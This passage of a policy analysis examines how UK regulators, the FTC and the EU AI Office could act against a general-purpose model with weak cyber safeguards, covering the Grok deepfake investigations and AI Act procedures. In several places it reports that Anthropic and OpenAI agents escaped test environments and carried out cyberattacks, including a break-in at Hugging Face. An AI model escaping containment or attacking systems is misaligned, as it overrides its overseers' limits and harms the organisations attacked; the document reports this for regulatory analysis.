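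This rule makes sense for most goods. A cooking thermometer should not need a medical certificate just because someone might take a child's temperature with it. But it also lets the developer of a general-purpose model avoid the strictest rules by claiming less about what the model is for. The model in the test case has no medical purpose, so neither the MHRA nor the FDA could hold up its release, even if half the country's doctors planned to use it.

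### How Ofcom and the ICO dealt with Grok

Online safety and data protection law can apply to AI systems without a narrow purpose, and British regulators have used both against Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from the American developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI. People can use Grok through its account on the social network X, which belongs to the same group, or through a separate service. In early January 2026 there were reports that people were using the account to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children.

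Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect British users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The case concerns X's duties under the Online Safety Act to take proportionate steps to stop people in the UK from encountering illegal intimate images, remove illegal content quickly once it knew of it, keep children away from pornography, and update its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service.

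The duty to update the risk assessment is the closest the Act comes to a rule on release. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or modified the Grok feature. A platform that launches a new AI tool without a proper assessment therefore breaks the law at launch, even if nobody has misused the tool. But the platform does not have to send the assessment to Ofcom and wait for a reply, so Ofcom will often learn of a poor assessment only after the launch. In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a feature that was already available.

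X introduced measures in January to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom's legal case has moved more slowly. By 14 October, nine months after opening it, Ofcom had made no finding against X and imposed no fine. It said that day that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it thinks X has broken the law, it must issue a provisional decision and give X the chance to respond before reaching a final decision.

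The investigation also found that, in some circumstances, X was still showing pornography to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. Nobody had complained about this at the start. X corrected the fault, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation but continues to monitor the age checks.

Ofcom could not investigate how people created illegal images in the separate Grok service because of what it called "gaps in the way chatbots are covered under the Act". Mondaq explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act can therefore cover a model when its output appears on a social network but not when only the user receives the output. Even so, after Ofcom approached SpaceXAI, the company blocked the separate service from creating images of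 real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images there.

These changes are the main outcome so far, and they came without a legal order. It is unclear how much Ofcom contributed to them, because X was facing widespread public anger and regulators in other countries, as well as a possible fine of a tenth of its worldwide revenue. The restrictions on the separate service suggest that a regulator can get a developer to make changes even where the regulator's powers are uncertain, at least when it regulates another business in the developer's group.

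In February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into both X and Grok's developer, and said it would examine how they had developed Grok as well as how they had deployed it. It could do so because the developer had apparently processed personal data, including images of identifiable people. Its questions include whether the companies used the data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards. City AM's *ICO opens probe into Elon Musk's Grok AI over sexualised content* noted that Ofcom was not then investigating the developer itself. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision.

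Data protection law has also affected developers that were not caught up in a scandal. By October 2026, ten developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) had changed, or promised to change, their data protection practices after the ICO intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that the ICO has now turned to AI agents and that its official Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". This is better evidence than the Grok case that an existing regulator can influence how companies build models, although the changes concern personal data and not dangerous capabilities.

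### Whether those powers would work in 28 days

The ICO can act quickly if there is a breach of data protection law. A company does not normally have to comply with an enforcement notice while an appeal is pending, but an urgent notice can require compliance after 24 hours. If a company plans processing that would put people at high risk and cannot reduce that risk sufficiently, it must also consult the ICO before it starts. The ICO then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and this period can be extended. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, told a parliamentary hearing that the ICO had "no veto as such" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

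The ICO has little basis for acting in the test case. A hacker who uses the model to steal medical records is breaking data protection law, but the developer does not process those records, and its duty to keep data secure applies to data it holds. The ICO might find a separate fault in how the developer collected its training data, and could then order the developer to correct that fault. It could not honestly use such an order to force a delay over cyber safeguards.

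Ofcom would have similar difficulty. The Act might not cover the model if programmers could use it only through their own software, with no search function and no way for users to share content. Even if the developer sold it inside a service that the Act covers, Ofcom would need to show a breach of duties on illegal content or child protection. Much of the model's output might be lawful, since security testers use the same techniques as criminals.

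If the Act did apply, Ofcom would have a remedy that HSE lacks. In serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service in the UK, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it. The court can grant an interim order if that is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Andrew Breeze, who directs Ofcom's policy on online safety technology, said in February that nobody had yet tested these powers.

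On 30 October 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to Ofcom's demands for detailed figures on content moderation. The companies had objected that the demands, made in February, were too broad and costly. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and the court will intervene on that point only if the decision is irrational. A company that calls a demand disproportionate must prove the extra burden with evidence.

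Ofcom can also send a notice to anyone it believes has the relevant information or could obtain it, which could include a developer that does not run a regulated service. The information must still help Ofcom carry out its own functions. The Straits Times reported in *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* that a potentially more important judgment, on how Ofcom calculates fees and fines, was still to come.

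So far the fines have been much smaller than the legal maximum. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information. The total is about 4 per cent of the £18 million that Ofcom can fine even a small company. The site then introduced age checks. A fine of that size can change a small website's behaviour, but it is little evidence of how a frontier developer would respond.

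### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC is the closest thing the United States has to a general regulator of business conduct. It can act directly against a developer that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly, whatever the developer's product does. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an investigation into these companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

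On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also asked for marketing material, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an official said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents.

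By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony. An investigation is not an accusation of breaking the law, but Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that this one might bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) identifies the probe's legal basis as unfair or deceptive acts. Deception is easier to apply to the test case than unfairness. If the developer told customers that independent experts had found its safeguards strong, while holding the institute's finding that they were inadequate, the FTC could act against the statement as misleading. The developer could then withdraw the claim and still release the model on schedule.

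The release itself could count as an unfair practice. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC does not have to wait for injury to occur. If it has reason to believe that a company is about to break the law, it can ask a federal court for an injunction, so in principle it could try to stop a release before it happens.

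A criminal's involvement does not necessarily defeat such a case. The FTC has long brought unfairness cases against companies whose poor security let hackers steal customer data, and in 2015 a federal appeals court allowed one against the hotel company Wyndham to proceed. But Wyndham had failed to protect its own guests' data, and an AI developer's lawyers would say that the victims of a future cyberattack might have no connection with the developer. They would also point to the model's benefits, which the FTC must weigh against the injury.

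The FTC's recent decisions would help them. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership and after the White House had asked it to review past AI cases, it set aside the resulting order. Rytr's tool was much less dangerous than a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, so the FTC might treat such a model differently. But the reversal shows that the agency's willingness to hold a toolmaker responsible for its customers' misconduct can change with its leadership.

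The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Companies often settle by accepting an order, which may last 20 years, and then face penalties for each violation of it. An order after this investigation could require Anthropic or OpenAI to test future models in a specified way. The requirement would be enforceable, but it would apply only to the companies under the order and would come too late for the release that prompted it.

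### The case for regulating AI by its use

The case for the British approach is stronger than its gaps might suggest, mainly because many risks depend on the setting in which people use a system, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out. If a chatbot invents a fact, it may do little harm in a pub quiz but may cause a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug. A test of the model can measure how often it invents facts, but a medicines regulator knows which facts matter, who checks the answer, and what happens if nobody does.

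Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the committee that the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, she said, the people had not permanently left. Some had returned across the land border from Ireland, and others had never boarded their flight. Examining the underlying model would not have revealed that the travel records were incomplete, because finding that out required knowledge of how people enter and leave Northern Ireland.

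Existing laws also avoid the need to define AI. Discrimination by an employer is unlawful whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Malcolm argued that the principles of data protection had survived earlier changes in technology, and that his staff got the best results by working with engineers at the start of product development. If Parliament passed a separate law for AI, a company selling diagnostic software might have to submit the same evidence to the MHRA and to an AI regulator, and could receive contradictory instructions.

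Breeze asked the committee to consider whether AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects the state mostly regulates sector by sector, or something closer to medicines. He said Ofcom understood developments in its own sectors well. Ofcom has about 100 technology experts, including, on one reading of his evidence, around 60 in AI and machine learning. A new authority would have to recruit such people, probably from the regulators that already employ them.

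Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, preferred to compare AI with medicines, an industry that does great good and can do great damage. She said that no developed country would do without a specific medicines regulator. The electricity comparison also gives her view some support. Different authorities regulate electric cars, hospital equipment and kettles, but none of them can repair a dangerous fault in the grid, and the state also regulates the companies that generate and supply the power.

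A model's developer can likewise create a fault that appears in thousands of products. If a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are weak, acting separately against each business that uses it would be slow and would miss the criminals who use it directly. Sector regulators, though well placed to judge the risks of particular uses, are therefore badly placed to deal with a fault that only the developer can correct. Rules for developers need not take work away from these regulators. Breeze himself accepted that there might be a coordinating body, provided it left matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom.

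### Why the test case falls between the regulators

Most of the powers in the table depend on how AI is used. The MHRA's powers require a medical purpose and the FCA's require a financial business, while Breeze described Ofcom's powers over AI as operating "at the deployment and use-case level". A developer that has just finished training a model may not have decided how it will be used, and its customers will find other uses. The ICO, the CMA and the FTC can reach a wider range of companies, but their powers require misuse of personal data, a distortion of competition, or harm to consumers.

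The feared harm could also occur in any sector, since a criminal could use the model against a hospital, a bank or a chain of shops. The FCA can require banks to defend themselves, and since 2023 makers of new internet-connected medical devices have had to show the FDA how they will deal with security weaknesses. These duties strengthen the defences of possible targets, but none makes anyone responsible for the tool that the attacker uses. Small organisations outside the regulated sectors may have hardly any protection.

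The duties that do exist often fall on the business that deploys the AI system. In its final inquiry report in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to these businesses, which are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. For example, an employer may be held responsible for discrimination by a recruitment tool it bought, without being able to see how the developer trained the tool. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

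Many regulators also act only after something has gone wrong. The EHRC recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded the case without its help. A successful claim can compensate him and may persuade other companies to check their software, but he has already lost work. Malcolm and Stephenson told the committee that their organisations had no power to approve new AI products in advance, and Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom does not have this power either.

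Some regulators have more expertise than others. Ofcom's team is large for a regulator, but Ofcom estimates that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 services. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal functions. Stephenson put the resulting real-terms cut at 35 per cent over ten years, during which the commission took on more work. Even a regulator with many AI specialists may have nobody who can judge whether a model would help an experienced hacker, and would then depend on AISI, as HSE would.

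Nobody has the job of finding the right regulator for a new problem. Ofcom, the ICO, the CMA and the FCA have worked together since 2020 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and Ofcom and the ICO coordinated their work on Grok. The forum does not include every authority with a role in AI, and it cannot tell its members to act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI and that the law was "patchy and confused". It warned that these gaps may leave people who suffer harm without redress.

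### What more money and coordination would change

The regulators who spoke to the committee mostly wanted resources and closer cooperation, which makes sense for the problems they described. The EHRC already has strong powers against discrimination, and with more money it could investigate systems before a worker or claimant complained. The ICO is gaining powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports at a company's expense, which will be more useful if it has staff who can understand the answers. Better funding could also shorten investigations like the one into X, though part of the delay comes from the company's right to respond.

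Coordination would help when several regulators each have some of the powers needed and none has noticed the whole problem. A coordinator could send them AISI's findings at once, decide who should lead, and stop them from duplicating demands on a developer. It could also tell ministers when a case fell outside every regulator's remit. Breeze said that fast-moving AI products often sit at a "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's responsibilities, where establishing who can act takes time.

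But more money and better coordination would not extend regulators' legal powers. With more engineers, the ICO could still act only on problems involving personal data, and working with Ofcom would not let the FCA regulate a model's criminal users. Parliament would have to change the law to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for, and to let an authority act on serious dangers that are not specific to any sector. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended both a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, although Parliament could also give some of the new powers to an existing body.

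In the test case, a well-funded coordinator might receive AISI's finding on the first day and have answers from all the relevant regulators within a week. The ICO could check the training data, the CMA could read the advertisements, and the FCA could warn banks to prepare for more attacks. The developer would still have no duty to these regulators to delay the release until its cyber safeguards were stronger.

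## How the EU can act against a general-purpose model, step by step

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies, including American ones, that develop general-purpose models and make them available in the EU. These duties apply whatever people use the models for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

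The AI Office would normally use its powers in the order set out in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Office can demand documents under Article 91, test the model under Article 92, and ask for changes or a withdrawal under Article 93. The Commission can impose fines under Article 101. The Commission does not always have to take every step, which matters if a release is only four weeks away.

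### The duties on developers

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to affect the whole EU market, for example by damaging public health or security. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in this category. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong in the category.

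Article 53 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models of every size. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training material. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, whereas HSE might find nobody in Britain on whom it could serve a notice.

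The safety requirements are in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. The text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. Some free and open-source models are exempt from parts of Articles 53 and 54, but models with systemic risk get no exemptions.

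The developer in the test case would almost certainly have to comply with Article 55, which requires it to reduce risks such as weak safeguards against cyberattacks. But the article does not specify how good those safeguards must be.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, fills in some of the detail. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework for judging four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company chooses the level of risk it will accept and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk is below that level. The Seoul commitments also let companies choose the level, but in the EU a public authority can demand the company's reasoning and test the model itself.

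The Code also requires the company to write a safety report on each model before release and give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the test case, the AI Office might therefore receive the full report about three weeks after the release.

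Some practices that officials describe as legal duties come from the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not mention outside experts. The Code calls for them, with exceptions. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff test the model well enough.

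A company that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as a signatory but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that does not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. A signatory may also get a smaller fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

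Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence under the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached Article 55, though a broken promise would be useful evidence. Companies may rely on the Code only until a European technical standard replaces it. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith.

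### Demanding documents

The Commission can ask for the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so in an urgent case the Commission could presumably ask for a reply within days.

The first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", but developers had to answer them. Under Article 91, which covers models, the developer "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for simple requests, and a refusal can lead to a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that for finished AI systems, by contrast, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer.

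The Commission has weaker powers to investigate on the spot. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, an early guide by a law firm, noted that the Commission could not interview staff or inspect offices when it investigated a model, although it can do both in cases about the largest online platforms. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Omnibus, added both powers for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office could therefore inspect a company's premises over its chatbot, but apparently not over the underlying model alone. HSE has stronger powers on this point under the older British law.

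### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents have not settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It does not have to request documents before investigating a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can prompt such an investigation by sending an alert. Before either kind of evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, where the EU's member states are represented.

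The Commission has much stronger powers of access than AISI or CAISI. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, it can demand the source code, the model's parameters and access to the computers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers are trying. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

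The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This guards against testers who depend on the companies they assess, but it may also rule out some of the most experienced people, because developers use them too. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have used METR. The regulation does not automatically exclude a group like METR, and the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel as experts without a public call for applications.

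### What a "request" under Article 93 compels

Under Article 93, once the Commission has enough information, it can "request" that the developer take measures ranging from fixing its documentation to recalling the model.

| What the Commission can request | Condition in Article 93, besides being "necessary and appropriate" | Use in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Very little, because these articles concern documents, copyright and representation |
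| Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Could require the eight-week fix |
| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None | Could keep the model off the EU market until the fix is ready |

The Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently fails to comply with a request, but it cannot carry out the requested measure itself. These articles do not let it shut down a developer's servers or, as Ofcom can in Britain, ask a court to make internet providers block the service. They also do not provide for prison sentences, as the Health and Safety at Work Act does.

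The Commission needs its own evaluation of a model to require better safeguards but, oddly, needs only to show that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate to take the whole model off the market. A finding by AISI or CAISI could lead the Commission to start an evaluation but could not replace one. In practice, a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough, and the Commission would struggle to answer without test results. The first row of the table also omits compliance with Article 55, so the Commission cannot simply tell a developer to obey its main safety duties.

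Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. In the test case, the developer might offer to release the model on time with its cyber abilities restricted, then lift the restriction after eight weeks. A binding promise could be ready within days, but only if the developer wanted to settle. If the developer later broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case, although Article 101 does not expressly list a broken commitment as a punishable failure.

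### The developer's rights and the emergency power

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* states that developers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's 2019 regulation on product inspections. The authority must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. It must also hear the company before it acts, allowing at least ten working days, unless the matter is too urgent. Ten working days is two weeks, so a normal hearing would take at least half of the 28 days in the test case.

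For urgent cases, the implementing regulation gives the Commission a power close to a stop order. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act. It does not have to evaluate the model first, so it could rely on a test by another institute.

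The Commission does not appear to have used its power to order interim measures, and a developer would have good arguments against it. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act contain nothing about such measures. The Commission wrote the power into rules that the Act lets it make on "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and a developer could argue that a ban on selling its model is neither. The Commission could reply that a power to investigate and fine is of little use if the damage occurs before the investigation ends, and that a committee of the member states gave a favourable opinion on the rules.

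It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that defied an interim order, because Article 101 does not list this as grounds for a fine. The Commission might have to prove the suspected infringement in full and fine the developer for that, or follow the order with a request under Article 93.

### What Article 101 punishes

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

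- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text applies this maximum to all four failures, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access. He calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. Whether a fine of this size outweighs the profit from releasing early depends on the company and how likely it thinks the fine is.

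The Commission could not impose a fine in time to stop the release in the test case. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. An earlier draft of the rules allowed only 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The developer can also see the evidence against it and challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. A fine for a hasty release might therefore come long after the developer has replaced the model with a newer one.

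### Does the Act apply before release?

All these powers depend on whether the Act covers unreleased models. Some journalists assume that it does. Stan (2026), for example, reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but the text of the Act only partly supports this claim.

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the whole Act (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals). If a model is still in its final tests four weeks before release, the developer can argue that the Commission has nothing to regulate yet.

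Other parts of the Act would make little sense if it had no effect before release. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this during training. Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. If the Commission rejects a developer's claim that its model is not among the most capable, the developer's duties date from when the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's FAQ. The Code also calls for companies to manage risk throughout a model's life and to finish their safety report before release.

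These provisions can be reconciled if a failure becomes punishable only when the model goes on the market. A recital (part of the explanatory text before the articles), quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), preserves the duty to comply once a model goes on the market after research and development. On this reading, a developer that tests its safeguards badly in March and releases the model in April breaks the Act in April. The AI Office could ask about the tests in March, and a sensible developer would answer, but the Office could not order the developer to delay the release. This reading fits most of the text, though no court has ruled on it.

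A Commission official took a similar position in October 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models that are already on the market, and Punto Informatico expects the Commission's view to lead to a legal dispute. Article 2(8) helps the Commission because it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking a real company's servers is operating in those conditions.

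Even if the official is right, that does not help with the test case, because the model has not escaped and, by the official's account, the rules do not yet apply to it.

A developer may have duties under the AI Act even when it uses a model only internally. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, an online service or a finished product. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it can also include a developer's use of the model in its own AI system. Purely internal processes are exempt if they do not affect other people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier developer that used a new model in its Paris office might therefore have duties before any customer had access to it.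 It is much less clear that the same use in San Francisco would count as placing the model on the EU market.

### The test case in Brussels

The optimistic timetable below assumes that the AI Act applies before release and that the institute sends its finding to the AI Office on the day it tells the developer, although the Act does not require a British or American institute to do so. Only the ten working days for the hearing come from the law. The other figures are guesses at what a well-prepared office could do.

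| Step | Time needed | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the developer, request documents and read them | 7 days | 7 |
| Consult the AI Board, choose testers and get access | 7 days | 14 |
| Test the model's safeguards | 14 days | 28, the planned release date |
| Hear the developer | 10 working days, or 14 days in all | 42 |
| Issue a request under Article 93 | 1 day | 43 |

The request would come on day 43, 15 days after the release. If the developer had started on the fix immediately, it would be ready on day 56, so the request would affect only the last 13 days that the model had weak safeguards. If the developer waited for the request before starting, the fix would not be ready until day 99.

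The Commission could save time by investigating a systemic risk, which would let it skip the request for documents, and by relying on urgency to skip the hearing. The testing would then end on day 21, and the request for better safeguards could go out on day 22, six days before the release. This schedule would require the AI Office to find qualified testers immediately and the developer to hand over the model without resisting. If the developer refused access, it would risk a fine months or years later, but the Commission would have no evaluation to support its request for safeguards.

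Interim measures would be faster, since they require neither an evaluation nor a request. The Commission might be able to decide within two weeks, using the institute's finding as evidence that the developer had failed to reduce a known risk. The developer would reply that the Act did not yet apply, and could quote the Commission official in support.

The AI Office could avoid this argument by preparing a decision during the four weeks and issuing it on the day of release, when the Act would undoubtedly apply. If the developer ran the model on its own servers and obeyed, customers in the EU would have access for only a few hours or days. For an open-weight model, a decision on the day of release would come too late. The decision would also cover only the EU, so a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

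### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office describes informal talks, or "technical compliance dialogues", as its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. It held such talks with developers throughout the year before its powers began.

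In May 2026 the Commission was still three months from having the power to demand access to models, so it depended on developers' cooperation. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about a model called Mythos but had not given it access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. AISI had already tested Mythos, which suggests that developers share models with institutes whose technical work they value, whatever the law requires of them.

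OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material and had not joined the informal talks.

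In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that companies got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself. Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there have been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. The Commission also wants to know whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 November the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its earlier requests, about eleven weeks after sending those requests, if Mätzler's date is right.

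Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said investigations were still possible, although Punto Informatico called these inquiries an investigation. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any model evaluation, Article 93 request, interim measure or fine against a developer of general-purpose models.

### Criticism of the AI Office's staffing, speed and independence

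Christoph wrote in May that the AI Office had far too few staff for its task. He argued that the unit overseeing the most capable models was small and that even fewer independent experts were qualified to test them. He cited a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has since added to the Office's work by making it supervise many of the AI systems that developers build on their own models.

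The Commission replies that it has the structures and expertise it needs. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser and can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These are improvements, but the test case would require a permanent team ready to test a model at a week's notice, and advisers cannot replace such a team.

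A staff shortage also makes the AI Office more dependent on what companies tell it. Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and two other groups urged EU leaders to fund the means to check developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

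The Commission's record with online platforms contains evidence for both critics and defenders of its speed. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining new powers over large platforms in 2023, and later against several other companies, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph nevertheless thinks the cases made platforms take the law more seriously. He also sees an advantage in having one enforcer for the whole EU, because national authorities have enforced data protection law unevenly. He argues that the AI Office's preference for dialogue will work if companies make binding commitments, but not if they offer only vague assurances.

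A patient approach makes sense for much of the Act. If a company's copyright policy is poor, a few months of discussion may produce a better one than an immediate fine would, and little is lost in the meantime. But patience is poorly suited to the test case, because the developer benefits from every week of talks until the release.

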